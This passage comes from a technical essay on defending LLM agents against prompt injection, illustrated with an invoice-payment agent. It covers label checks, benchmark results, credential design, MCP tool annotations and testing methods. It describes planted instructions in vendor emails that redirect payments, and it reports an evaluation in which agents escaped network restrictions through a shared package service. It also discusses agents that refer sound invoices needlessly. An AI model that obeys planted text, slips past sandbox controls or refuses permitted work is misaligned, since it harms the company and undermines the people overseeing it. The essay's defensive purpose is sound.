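| CaMeL, AgentDojo's Slack suite | 62–81% | 19–29% | 0% | 0% |
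| ELBA, AgentDojo's Slack suite | 67–86% | 38–48% | 0% | 0% |
| APPA, Bench-Corp | 90.0–92.5% | 88–90% | 30.0–39.5% | 0% |

The task figures for the first four rows come from runs without an attack. Only comparisons within a row are reliable, because the rows use different models and tasks, except for CaMeL and ELBA, which shared both. SPA ran on GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, and a stronger one might write better plans. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that CaMeL's loss will shrink for that reason. But SPA's loss comes mainly from its label check rather than poor planning. In the single-request test, the check stopped about 53% of all runs, usually because the plan used low-trust tool output in a call that required higher trust. Many legitimate jobs do this, including paying an invoice that arrived by email.

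SPA's checks also stopped very few attacks, because few succeeded without them (four of 949 attempts on single requests). On the version with several requests, two of the remaining successes were AgentDojo scoring errors, since SPA had rejected the plan in both runs. The useful result of that test is that when an earlier request had saved information a later one needed, SPA retrieved it 89.9% of the time with the checks on and 95.4% with them off.

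APPA lost only a few points on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 multi-step office workflows. The recovery options explain much of this. With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 87–89% of the tasks. It completed 35.0% without suggested remedies and 56.5% without branches, still with no successful attacks. A system that only blocks may therefore prevent as many attacks but complete far fewer tasks.

Kravchenko and colleagues chose the policies for these tests themselves, and a company may need to do a lot of work to write policies that fit its tasks so closely. They observed no successful attack in 1,320 protected runs, but those runs repeat only 44 task designs. They also configured the two versions of FIDES that APPA outperformed and left out several of the rules that Bench-Corp tests, so the comparison shows little about FIDES itself.

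On the memory tasks in AgentThreatBench, the study's other benchmark, APPA completed 71 of 150 under normal prompts, and one FIDES version completed all 150. But that version didn't check what passed from memory to the user, which left it open to attack. When the prompt encouraged the model to follow planted instructions, 103 of 150 memory attacks succeeded against it.

### What a benchmark shows when every attack fails

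AgentDojo's Slack suite combines 21 tasks with five attacks, making 105 pairs. *Language-Based Agent Control*, first published in May 2026 and since revised, reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 resisted the attack in all 105 pairs with the label checks off. Both CaMeL and ELBA still gave outside text to a separate model call in this setting, so the result isn't a test of the models alone. But Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their study because leading models resist its attacks without any defense.

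Since older models such as GPT-4o were much easier to deceive, a company might reasonably ask whether it still needs label checks.

The 105 failures are weak evidence that it doesn't. Even if they were a random sample of the attacks a company will face, the true success rate could be as high as 2.8% (at 95% confidence, since 0.972¹⁰⁵ ≈ 0.05). They aren't a random sample, because a real attacker looks for whatever works against the current model. Zhou and colleagues cite GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, which consistently got past the defenses of GPT-5.5.

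They therefore simulated a successful deception. Whenever ELBA passed text with a planted instruction to a model, the harness removed the real task and left only the text, so the attacker's instruction became the model's task. They ran the 105 pairs seven times for each model. Between 16% and 42% of the attacks succeeded without the checks, and none succeeded with them. The checks also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed from 67–76% to 40–48%.

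The simulation separates two quantities that an ordinary benchmark multiplies together. Let p be the probability that an attack deceives the model, and q the probability that a deceived model does the damage. The attack then succeeds with probability

p × q

Better models reduce p, but nobody knows what p will be for attacks that don't exist yet. Label checks reduce q, and q is zero for actions that the policy correctly forbids, regardless of the attack. AgentDojo now provides little information about p for the newest models. It can still measure how much a defense reduces task completion, which requires no attacks, and it provides realistic tasks for measuring q.

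### Labels that spread too far

CaMeL's interpreter can track a value through a program, but nobody can track it reliably through a language model. The model mixes all its input, so the safe assumption is that its output depends on everything in its context. Suppose a model drafts a message about the payment date while the directory entry is in its context. The draft may not depend on the account number, but it still gets the label "finance only", and so does any text that uses the draft. Researchers call this spread of labels to unrelated data *label creep*. If it goes on long enough, nearly everything has the most restrictive label, and the labels no longer show which data needs protection.

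In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often an input has no visible effect on the output. They took the prompts that open-source programs send to language models, filled in plausible values, and had three other models judge which values the output reflected. Between 12% and 14% of the values had no visible effect.

Two obvious ways to detect such inputs don't work well. Deleting an input to see whether the output changes can miss repeated information. If the same account number appears in the email and its attachment, deleting either one changes nothing, although the output depends on the number. Calculating how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input can miss the inputs behind high-probability answers, because this measure contains the factor 1 − p, where p is now the probability the model gives to the word it chose. If the model gives "no match" a probability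 of 99%, the measure barely registers the two account numbers that led to this answer. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, about one output in five had at least that probability.

Sightline instead uses *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text as it produces each word. Xu and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, an input can affect the output only if later positions attend to it. But a model can also attend to text it doesn't use, and weak attention doesn't prove that an input is irrelevant. Sightline therefore learns from labeled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use. It then sets its threshold so that, on average, it misses no more than a chosen share of the real dependencies.

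With that share set at 1%, Sightline removed 44–66% of the unnecessary labels on unseen programs, compared with 22–38% for the best of seven other methods. Sightline took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call, while asking a large model to judge a single input took about 13 seconds and cost four cents.

Xu and colleagues also replayed 120 steps from a Qwen3-8B agent under attack in AgentDojo. Sightline removed half of the label creep and missed 3.9% of the real dependencies. A policy that blocked every consequential call still labeled untrusted stopped all 34 calls that would have carried out an attack. This is encouraging but imprecise, since a sample of 34 is compatible with up to 8% of such calls getting through.

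The guarantee also holds only on average, and it assumes that new calls resemble those used to set the threshold. An attacker has an incentive to write text that doesn't resemble them. The company should therefore keep the cautious label for the account that receives a payment and accept some unnecessary blocks. Sightline is better suited to internal summaries and drafts, where a missed dependency does less harm. A company that uses a hosted model can't see that model's attention, but it can run the recorded call through an open model instead, which was about as accurate in the tests.

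Better detection doesn't help when the output actually uses the restricted input. The agent's note to the reviewer compares the email with the directory entry, so the label ({finance}, low) is correct. Under this label, the harness may let the reviewer read the note but shouldn't treat it as evidence on the approval screen.

The company can also avoid some label creep by choosing what each label covers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests using existing boundaries, such as separate messages or the website a piece of text came from. For the invoice agent, a single label for the whole mailbox would be too coarse. It would be better to label each field of the directory entry separately, because the vendor's name is much less sensitive than its account number.

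### Are the checks worth their cost?

The strongest objection to label checks is that they can leave an agent completing only a third of its tasks, and such an agent isn't worth having. Girrens and Wang concede that strict integrity rules conflict with ordinary work. They suggest labeling individual fields, setting a separate trust requirement for each argument in a call, and adding narrow endorsements. Zhou and colleagues point out that a blocked call needn't make the task fail if a person can approve the call. The checks can also reduce the number of approvals, because calls that pass don't need one.

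These replies are more convincing for the invoice agent than for a general assistant. The invoice agent needs only a few releases, and its contract already contains them, while a general assistant will keep running into blocks that nobody anticipated. If the payment service takes the account number straight from the directory, a planted instruction can't replace the number, so the invoice agent may not need a general label system at all.

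Enforcing where a value comes from also prevents accidental errors. Zhou and colleagues had agents compile lists of references on 100 computer science topics. An ordinary agent with web search got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 references. ELBA accepted only entries fetched from a bibliographic database, and none of its 925 references had such an error. Similarly, an agent can't introduce a wrong digit into an account number if it can't type the number itself.

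Wrong labels are a more serious problem, because every guarantee assumes that the labels are right. If an employee puts a false account number into the directory, the number gets high trust and the payment passes. A label that is too strict is less dangerous, but it blocks legitimate work.

Some systems reduce manual labeling. FlowSeal identifies a record's owner from existing data, such as the sender of an email or a document's list of permitted readers. APPA marks the results of an unlabeled tool as "unknown" and lets the agent continue until a sensitive call depends on them. If no approved procedure can then determine the label, APPA blocks the call. A company can therefore start with the payment tool and add other labels later. The invoice agent has so few sources that someone in finance could review all its labels in an afternoon. Labeling gets harder when the data passes through other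 companies' services, which may drop the labels.

A check also protects only the paths it covers. During the OpenAI evaluation in which agents broke into Hugging Face, direct network access was restricted, but the agents used a shared service for software packages to reach the internet and to communicate between runs that should have been isolated. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that this shows incomplete protection, not that protection is impossible. That seems right, but the company still has the difficult job of finding such paths before an agent does. If the invoice agent could write to a shared folder that the outside supplier's tool also reads, a perfect check on outgoing email wouldn't keep the account number inside the company.

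## Keeping the terms intact across tools, services and other agents

The invoice agent's payment order passes through the harness, a policy check and perhaps a program that converts it into the bank's format before the payment service acts on it. These programs may come from different teams or companies, and each may represent a payment differently. A limit in the contract protects the company only if it reaches the payment service intact or an earlier program has already enforced it.

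### How a precise rule becomes a broad permission

Zhou and Zhang give an example of a limit that gets lost. A user allows an agent to send one summary, and only to Alice, and the written policy records both restrictions correctly. But the system then issues a credential that contains only a general permission to send mail. The mail service verifies that the credential is genuine, and would also deliver the summary to Bob.

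Clause 18 of the invoice contract could lose its limits in the same way. It lets the agent send an invoice number and a payment date to the vendor's address on file. If the narrowest permission the mail service offers is "send mail", the agent's token lets it send any text, including the vendor's account number, to any recipient. Checking the token more carefully wouldn't help, because the token doesn't contain the clause's limits.

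Zhou and Zhang state what a correct translation requires:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

- P is the approved policy.
- M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that put the policy into practice.
- E(M(P)) is everything those credentials and checks would allow to happen.
- α translates these concrete effects into the policy's vocabulary. For example, it turns a call to the mail service into "send the summary to Alice".
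- ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits.

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left must also be on the right, so the controls must not make anything possible that the policy doesn't permit. In the mail example, the controls make it possible to send the summary to Bob, which the policy doesn't permit.

The condition covers everything the system could do, so a log with no violations doesn't prove that the system meets it. An agent may have sent a thousand correct messages using a token that would also have let it send the whole vendor directory to a stranger. Controls that also block some permitted messages still meet the condition, although they prevent some useful work.

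The company can meet clause 18 by keeping the mail token away from the agent. A small program holds the token and accepts only an invoice number from the agent. It takes the date and the address from the company's records, fills in the template and sends the message. Zhou and Zhang's survey includes a similar system, SUDP, in which a custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the operation the user approved. The company's arrangement fails if the agent has any other way to send mail.

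Software can check the condition automatically if the policy and the effects are written in a suitably restricted formal language, no tool can act outside the monitored paths, and α never leaves out an effect. The last requirement is easy to violate. For example, if the vendor's billing address is a mailing list, α has to translate a message to that address into a message to everyone on the list.

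### Describing what a tool really does

A tool's name and arguments often don't reveal all its effects. Zhou and Zhang therefore propose *effect contracts*, which state what a tool operation may read, what data it may send and to whom, and what it may change in outside systems. A program can compare the contract with the approved policy before the tool runs.

Suppose the outside supplier's tool in the inventory checks the tax numbers on invoices. Its effect contract might contain these entries:

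| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reads | The vendor's name and tax number, which the agent passes to it |
| Sends | Both items |
| Recipients | The supplier's server and the tax authority |
| Changes | Nothing |
| Uncertain | How long the supplier keeps the data |

Suppose the supplier starts passing both items to a credit-rating firm. The tool's name, arguments and results stay the same, so an interface check would miss the change. An up-to-date effect contract would list the new recipient, and the company would have to decide whether its existing grant covers this disclosure.

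Finding out about the change is difficult. Zhou and Zhang suggest combining analysis of the tool's code with records of past runs and the developer's description. If nobody outside the supplier can inspect the code, the company can run the tool in an isolated environment and track the data it sends. This wouldn't show what happens after the data reaches the supplier's server, so where the credit-rating firm is concerned, the company depends on its legal agreement with the supplier.

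If an effect contract omits an effect, a violation can get through, and if it lists an effect the tool can't produce, the check blocks legitimate work. Zhou and Zhang consider keeping these descriptions accurate an open research problem. Some existing systems already do part of this work. In AC4A, each application supplies functions that use a call's arguments to determine which permissions it needs. ceLLMate links an action such as making a purchase to the web requests that carry it out.

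### Checking every change between approval and payment

An accurate description of each tool still doesn't show that the order reaching the payment service is the one the reviewer approved. CONTINUITY, which Zheng and Yang published in September 2026, addresses this by giving every component on the path a contract:

C = (A, G, P, M)

A holds the component's assumptions, G its guarantees, and P (no longer the policy) the fields it must preserve. M lists the changes it may make, each with a test that the change has to pass. For the invoice, the contracts might look like this:

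| Component | Assumes | Guarantees | Must preserve | May change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | An authorized person or event started the task | The order carries its sources and limits | All fields | Nothing |
| Policy gateway | The harness's guarantee | The order complies with the current policy | All fields | Nothing |
| Adapter | The gateway's guarantee | The order is in a form the payment service can execute | Amount, invoice number, sources, limits | The payee, from a directory entry to an account number |

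The *adapter* is the program that converts the order. Each component's assumptions must match what earlier components have guaranteed. If the gateway rejects an order, it issues no guarantee, so the adapter's output can't pass the final check.

Suppose purchasing has confirmed the vendor's new account by phone and updated the directory, and the reviewer has approved the payment. The approved order identifies the payee by an alias, "directory entry 312, version 5". The adapter has to replace this alias with the account number, so a rule against any change to an approved order would stop every payment.

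But an adapter that has a bug, or that an attacker controls, can insert a different account number and sign the result. The payment service then receives an order with a valid signature, from a known component, for a permitted operation and the approved amount. A one-time permit for the finished order wouldn't help if the system issued it after the adapter's change, because the permit would match the altered order.

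CONTINUITY therefore requires a *witness*, a signed statement from the directory that entry 312 stands for a particular account. Let v be the approved payee, v′ the payee in the finished order, and w the witness. A separate program, the verifier, accepts the change only if

v = alias(w) and v′ = account(w)

The witness also specifies the task, the component and an expiry time, so the adapter can't reuse it for another payment. The adapter can't write its own witness because it doesn't have the directory's signing key.

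The adapter's signature on the order proves that the adapter produced it, but not that the adapter was entitled to change the payee or that the new value refers to the same account as the old one. Having every component sign its output wouldn't solve this, since a faulty component can also sign incorrect output. Zheng and Yang compare their approach to systems that protect software from tampering during production by authenticating each authorized step as well as the finished program.

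The verifier can't check whether an account really belongs to the vendor, so it would still accept a false number from the directory. The invoice agent may not need a witness, since the payment service can read the directory itself. Witnesses are more useful when the order passes through several programs and the last one can't read the directory.

A component can also do damage by dropping a field. If the adapter removes the record of where an account number came from, the payment service can't distinguish an order based on the directory from one based on the email. It has to refuse both orders or risk paying the wrong one. Zheng and Yang prove more generally that if a later decision depends on a missing field, some cases that need different decisions become indistinguishable.

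Some values, such as the amount billed, legitimately come from the vendor's email. CONTINUITY accepts such a value only with a signed release that covers that exact value, one field and one task. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) also ties each released value to one field. The aim is to prevent *authority laundering*, in which text that should serve only as evidence ends up selecting or authorizing an action. For example, a file path from an error log may fill the path field of a tool call, but text from the log may not determine which tool is called or whether the call is approved.

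### Tests with 32 kinds of fault

Zheng and Yang tested CONTINUITY on 32 kinds of fault, including a missing source label, a changed destination, an expired release and a repeated action. They placed each fault in four settings (email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents) and made 20 variants of each combination, for a total of 2,560 attacks. For comparison, they ran the same attacks against six configurations that lack some of the checks.

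| Configuration | Attacks that caused a harmful effect |
|---|---|
| No checks | 100% |
| List of permitted tools | 100% |
| Policy gateway | 96.9% |
| Policy gateway that also checks sources | 84.4% |
| Permit for the exact final action | 81.3% |
| Policy gateway and permit for the final action | 65.6% |
| CONTINUITY | 0% |

The strongest incomplete configuration checks the request at the gateway and protects the finished action, but it doesn't check what the adapter does in between. CONTINUITY also completed all 700 legitimate tasks, each of which required resolving an alias, and escalated all 200 tasks that used an outside value without a release.

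Zheng and Yang, who created the system and founded the company ZAST.AI, ran these deterministic conformance tests. The tests show that the software applies its rules correctly to prepared cases. No language model took part, and each attack started with the harmful request already written. The 20 variants of each fault differ only in details such as names and amounts, so there are 128 distinct cases. The 65.6% corresponds to 84 of them, and a different selection of faults would have produced a different figure. Zheng and Yang warn against reading the zero as an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

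They also switched off one check at a time, which shows more clearly what each contributes. Without the checks on component contracts, 24 of the 128 cases caused harm again, and without the witness check, eight did. Switching off the rule that a component may not increase its authority made no difference, because other checks caught the same faults.

The whole process took a median of 7.17 milliseconds, a negligible delay for an invoice, though this excludes network, model and storage delays. Most of the effort goes into writing the contracts, managing the signing keys and defining a test for every permitted change. The prototype has only one such test, for aliases. A company that pays in several currencies would need another for converting amounts, along with a trusted source of exchange rates.

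### When the source is missing from the start

CONTINUITY can preserve a source label only if the information has one when it enters the chain. Ahn and Lee (2026), in *From Observations to Authorized Actions*, studied a case where it doesn't. Agents on Android phones often read the screen through the accessibility interface that screen readers use. When an app displays web content, the fields they inspected name the app but not the website that supplied each piece of text. An advertisement inside a trusted app therefore appears to come from the app.

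An invoice agent that worked through a screen could have the same problem. If the company's purchasing portal displayed vendors' documents beside the company's own records, everything would seem to come from the portal, and the harness couldn't enforce a rule to accept account numbers only from the directory.

Ahn and Lee built two prototypes. The first tracked which apps the agent had recently read and withheld actions after it had read an untrusted one. In the tested runs, this stopped every attack they selected, but it also withheld harmless messages, and old records affected a later task that involved no untrusted content. The second used a modified browser that reported the website behind each selected item, which allows a much narrower rule. This prototype isn't ready for use, partly because nothing yet authenticates the browser's reports. If a company can choose, reading the directory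 through a database interface is safer than reading it from a screen.

### How MCP servers describe their tools

MCP gives servers a standard way to describe some of a tool's effects. Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach *annotations* to each tool. According to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, four of them describe the tool's behavior:

| Annotation | Meaning | Assumed if missing |
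|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | No |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may be destructive and not just add something | Yes |
| idempotentHint | The client can safely repeat the same call | No |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties or content | Yes |

The defaults assume the worst. A client might skip the confirmation step for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one.

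However, the danger of a tool depends on which other tools the agent has. The post cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The invoice agent has all three, since it reads the vendor directory and a stranger's email and can have messages sent to vendors. Clause 18's fixed template limits the external communication, but no annotation on a single tool would show that the agent has all three.

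The four hints also describe the tool, not the data it returns. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification lets a result carry its own annotations for audience, priority and modification time. Its only example audiences are "user" and "assistant", which are too coarse for a label such as ({finance}, high). The modification time is closer to what the contract needs, although the date a directory entry last changed isn't necessarily the date it was last confirmed with the vendor.

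SEP-1913, a proposal from people at GitHub and OpenAI, would add labels for trust and sensitivity. A summary on the page for a related proposal, *SEP-1862*, lists labels for sensitive data, private data, outside content and suspected malicious activity, as well as a record of where the data came from. Each item in a search result could have its own labels, and later requests could carry them to other tools. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post, sensitivity could rise during a session but never fall, and the record of sources could only grow, which resembles the combination rule for labels.

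SEP-1913 was still a draft in April 2026, when the Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up a group to discuss it and similar proposals. The group can only make recommendations. *Key Changes* (2026), the protocol's list of what was new in its July revision, doesn't include the proposal. That revision did add some smaller aids. When a client reads a resource, the server must now state how long the client may keep a copy and whether shared intermediaries may store one. The revision also added a convention for passing along an identifier that links the logs of different services.

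Under SEP-1913, each server would still describe itself, and a malicious server can declare a tool read-only and then delete files. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it can't trust. The protocol requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but according to the March post, most clients trust any server that someone has installed.

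In *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, Metere (2026) likewise argues that MCP standardizes messages but not trust. The client reads the server's own list of tools and has no rule for which servers or tools are off limits. Metere proposes an admission step based on attested information about the server.

The March post suggests asking whether each proposed annotation is a hint or a contract. An annotation that is useful only when true is a contract, and its guarantee belongs in the authorization system or the runtime. By that test, a statement that the tax-number tool won't forward data is a contract, and the company needs network controls or a legal agreement to back it up.

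Annotations from a trustworthy server are still useful. The company runs both the directory server and the harness, so it can trust what the directory server declares. It can also send its own labels in `_meta`, a field that MCP provides for extra information. Off-the-shelf clients would ignore these labels, but the company's harness could read them. The harness should assign a low trust level to every result from the outside supplier's tool, whatever its server declares.

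### Passing work to another agent

The company might divide the job so that one agent reads the invoice, another compares it with the order and a third prepares the payment. South and colleagues propose a *delegation token* for the first handoff, from the user to an agent. The user signs the token, which identifies both the user and the agent and can state limits and an expiry time. A service can then verify whom the agent is acting for.

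When that agent delegates part of the task, Song applies this rule:

allowed(sub-agent) ⊆ allowed(parent) ∩ authority(user)

Suppose the parent agent can read purchase orders and the whole mailbox, while the clerk who started the task can read purchase orders and payroll records. The sub-agent may then read at most the purchase orders. If only the parent's permissions counted, the clerk could use the sub-agent to read colleagues' mail, and if only the clerk's counted, the sub-agent could open payroll records that the parent can't. The intersection is an upper limit, and the parent should pass on less if the subtask needs less.

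Song uses software outside the model to determine the permissions at every handoff. If the delegating agent reported them itself, a planted instruction could make it report more permissions than it has.

Some credentials enforce part of this rule by design, because a holder can narrow them but not broaden them. Zhou and Zhang's survey describes CAPMAS, which uses *macaroons*, a type of credential that Google researchers introduced in 2014. The service that issues a macaroon computes a code t₀ from a secret key K and the credential's identifier. Each new restriction r replaces the code with a new one:

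t₀ = MAC(K, identifier)

t₁ = MAC(t₀, r₁)

t₂ = MAC(t₁, r₂)

A MAC (message authentication code) works like a hash function that also takes a secret as input. Suppose r₁ is "directory entry 312 only" and r₂ is "until 6 p.m. today". The sub-agent receives the identifier, both restrictions and t₂. To remove the time limit, it would need t₁, which it can't compute from t₂. The service knows K, so it can recompute the chain and check both restrictions. Unlike ContextNest's chain of hashes, this chain depends on a secret, so only someone with K or an earlier code could rebuild it.

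A macaroon doesn't ensure that the limits are right. CAPMAS selects scopes by how well their meaning matches the task, and Zhou and Zhang note that this selection may depend on a model. If the first credential is too broad, every copy remains too broad until someone adds a restriction. The service also has to be able to check the restrictions. For example, a directory can't enforce "only for paying this vendor" if it has no way to determine why an agent is reading an entry.

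Agents also pass each other references, such as the number of a prepared payment. The MCP specification advises servers that authenticate their callers to treat such a reference only as a name and to check the caller's authority on every call. Otherwise, an agent meant only to compare invoices with orders could release a payment because it had seen the payment's number.

A guess can turn into a fact during a handoff in much the same way that a permission can grow. Song therefore requires agents to pass on verified facts, unverified hypotheses and known limitations separately. For the invoice, before anyone has called the vendor, the handoff might contain:

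| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verified facts | The email and directory entry 312 give different account numbers |
| Hypotheses | The vendor has changed banks |
| Limitations | Nobody has confirmed the change with the vendor |

The receiving agent must not treat the hypothesis as a fact without checking it independently. If two agents report conflicting findings, the coordinating agent has to verify the evidence or report the uncertainty, even if one of them sounds more confident. Software can check that all three parts are present, but not that the sender sorted its statements correctly. Requiring a log entry for each verified fact would help, because the receiving agent could look up the entry.

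Santos-Grueiro allows an agent to copy untrusted text as evidence, but the text counts as attacker-writable again when it reaches another agent that can take actions. If the first agent quotes the vendor's email in its note, the payment agent should trust the quotation no more than it would trust the email.

### Two agents and one payment

Agents can exceed a limit together even if each stays within its own. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates the purchase to two others, each with permission to buy one item, and together they buy two. The intersection rule doesn't prevent this, because the first agent also had permission to buy one.

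The same could happen with invoice 4417 if two agents both try to make the approved payment of 7,200 euros. Clause 16 requires the payment service to add up all payments for an invoice, but this fails if the service checks the total first and records the payment later:

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests payment, passes the check | | 0 euros |
| 2 | | Requests payment, passes the check | 0 euros |
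| 3 | Pays 7,200 euros | | 7,200 euros |
| 4 | | Pays 7,200 euros | 14,400 euros |

The service therefore has to check the remaining amount and reserve it in one indivisible step. Agent A's request then reserves the full 7,200 euros, and agent B's request fails before any money moves.

Song reduces the risk by giving every change to an outside system one named owner. Other agents may propose a payment, for example, but only the owner can initiate it. The owner can still pay twice if it retries a request that timed out.

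Services usually detect duplicate requests by an identifier that stays the same across attempts. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may change the request when it retries. After a timeout, it might split the payment in two or switch to another tool, and the new requests would have new identifiers. For invoices, the harness can attach the invoice number to every payment request, and the company can count all payments against that number, whichever tool the agent uses. This requires all the payment tools to share one record.

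After a timeout, it may be unclear whether the payment went through. If the system releases the reserved amount, another agent could pay the invoice again, and if it never releases the amount, the vendor may never get paid. Zhou and Zhang would keep a record of the unresolved request and check its status with the service. Until the outcome is known, the company should keep the 7,200 euros reserved, because a late payment is usually easier to fix than a duplicate one. If the service can't report the outcome, someone in accounts payable has to check the bank statement.

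## Testing, changing and ending a contract

The invoice agent's contract has 25 clauses, and the company has to test whether the running system follows them, both before release and again after changes. It also has to decide what happens to unfinished work when it withdraws the agent's permission.

### Turning clauses into test cases

Song sorts test situations into four groups: nominal, boundary, failure and adversarial. Each entry describes the situation, the state of the evidence and the expected outcome, and lists the rules it tests. A simple program can then confirm that every rule has at least one situation and one automated check. One entry from each group might look like this for the invoice agent:

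| Group | Situation | Expected outcome | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | An invoice for 2,400 euros agrees with its order after tax, and the account numbers match | The agent pays into the account in the directory without a referral | 7, 15, 16 |
| Boundary | The same, but for exactly 5,000 euros, and then for 5,000.01 euros | The agent pays the first and refers the second | 16 |
| Failure | The directory times out, and the email contains an account number | The agent doesn't pay, reports that the directory entry is missing, and refers the invoice | 9 |
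| Hostile | An email gives a new account for 7,200 euros, claims that finance has approved it, and asks for two payments of 3,600 euros | No money moves, the reviewer sees both account numbers, and the sender learns neither the stored number nor anything else | 10, 14, 16, 17 |

The test should grade the result rather than the steps taken to reach it, because an agent may reasonably read the order before the policy. For the same reason, Song warns against replaying recorded tool responses in a fixed sequence. An agent that harmlessly swapped two lookups would get the wrong document and fail the test. The stand-in tools should instead select each response based on the request's arguments. They should also reproduce the blanks and errors in the real data, since a test directory without them would never trigger clause 9.

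Clause 16 relies on a reviewer, so the company has to test its reviewers too. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a standard format for evidence about financial agents. They suggest occasionally inserting a wrong proposal, intercepting it before it takes effect, and measuring how often reviewers catch it. If the approval log shows that people accept everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings indicate.

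### Counting needless referrals

Song assigns every run to one of five outcome classes, from the most to the least serious:

- *Prohibited action*: the agent paid into an unlisted account or disclosed the stored number.
- *Incorrect conclusion*: it reported that the amounts agreed when they didn't.
- *Avoidable abstention*: it referred an invoice that it had the evidence and authority to pay.
- *Appropriate abstention*: it referred an invoice because evidence was missing or the contract required a referral.
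- *Correct resolution*: it paid a sound invoice correctly.

Suppose three agents process the same 100 test invoices, of which they should pay 70 and refer 30:

| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited action | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Incorrect conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoidable abstention | 70 | 4 | 0 |
| Appropriate abstention | 30 | 30 | 28 |
| Correct resolution | 0 | 66 | 70 |

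Agent A refers everything, yet it ties with B if the company counts only violations. If the company counts only correct outcomes, C scores highest, with 98, although it made two payments it should have referred. Needless referrals can also weaken human review, since a reviewer who has approved 70 sound invoices in a row may stop reading them.

An experiment with real models produced a similar tie. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested how models recover after a tool call times out. The prompt supplied a valid key that made a retry safe, along with an irrelevant second key. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered safely in 39 of 40 trials when the second key was described as "alternative", but in only 22 of 40 when it was described as "unrelated", leaving the other 18 unresolved. The model caused no duplicates under either wording, so counting duplicates would not have revealed the difference.

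Averaging the classes into one score would hide the violations again. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time may cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. The paper also found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability across 15 models. It dates from February 2026, so it doesn't cover current models.

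### Why one successful run isn't enough

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. A single success therefore proves little. *pass^k* (read "pass to the k") is stricter, because it counts a test case as passed only if all k trials succeed. If each trial succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds in 98% of trials has a probability of 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85 of succeeding in eight in a row. At 95% per trial, the probability is 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66. The similarly named *pass@k* requires only one success in k trials, so at 95% per trial it is practically 100% for eight trials. That figure is of little use to a vendor whose invoice the agent handles only once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many studies report only the single-trial success rate, often from one run.

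The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that real results often deviate from it. Failures may cluster in particular cases. If an agent handles 19 of 20 cases perfectly and always fails the twentieth, its average and its pass^8 rate are both 95%, whereas the formula gives a pass^8 rate of 66%. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analysis, found similar persistent failures. In one group of tasks, 11 of 13 agents didn't get a single task right on all three attempts. Clustered failures are easier to repair because the team knows where to look, so it should report pass^k separately for each situation.

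Song requires every trial to succeed for rules on safety, authority and abstaining, with three to five trials per case. This is a weak test for a single case, because an agent that breaks a rule in 5% of trials still passes all five with probability 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

More trials help, but slowly. Suppose the agent completes 300 independent trials without a violation. The highest violation rate p still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

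(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.01. An agent that breaks the contract once in every hundred runs would still produce a clean record about 5% of the time. A company with 20,000 invoices a year could therefore face up to 200 violations. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n clean trials is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

Running the same cases repeatedly produces fewer independent trials than runs. If the company runs 60 situations five times each and the agent behaves the same way every time, the company has evidence from 60 situations, not 300, and the upper limit is nearly 5%. Even 300 different situations wouldn't be a random sample of future attacks, so the payment service still needs its own checks.

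### Testing what the agent could have done

Zhou and Zhang want evaluations to count forbidden effects that remain possible as well as those that occur, since access that the agent never used doesn't appear even in a clean log.

One way to find such access is to leave the model out. An engineer takes the agent's credentials into a test copy of the company's systems and attempts every action the contract forbids. The results might be:

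| Forbidden action | Violations in 300 runs | Direct attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Pay into an account that isn't in the directory | 0 | Blocked |
| Send the stored account number to an outside address | 0 | Succeeded |
| Open the payroll folder | 0 | Succeeded |

In the last two rows, only the model's good behavior prevents a violation, even though all three rows look equally good in the middle column. A new model or a clever email could change that behavior. Removing the access fixes the problem for every future model too.

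Tests that attempt actions directly cover only the actions somebody lists, and combinations are easy to miss. Zhou and Zhang therefore suggest changing conditions during a test, for example by revoking a grant while two agents retry the same request. They also count permitted plans that the system wrongly rejects, so that a system can't score well by blocking everything.

### Which changes require a new version

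Most events that alter an agent's behavior happen outside the team that runs it. A provider retires a model, or finance revises a rule. Hsu and colleagues attach two things to each claim about an agent: an expiry date, and a list of changes that cancel the claim or require a partial retest. Their format is a working draft, and they report no trial of it, but the list is easy to adopt. For the invoice agent, it might read:

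| Event | New contract version? | What to retest | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
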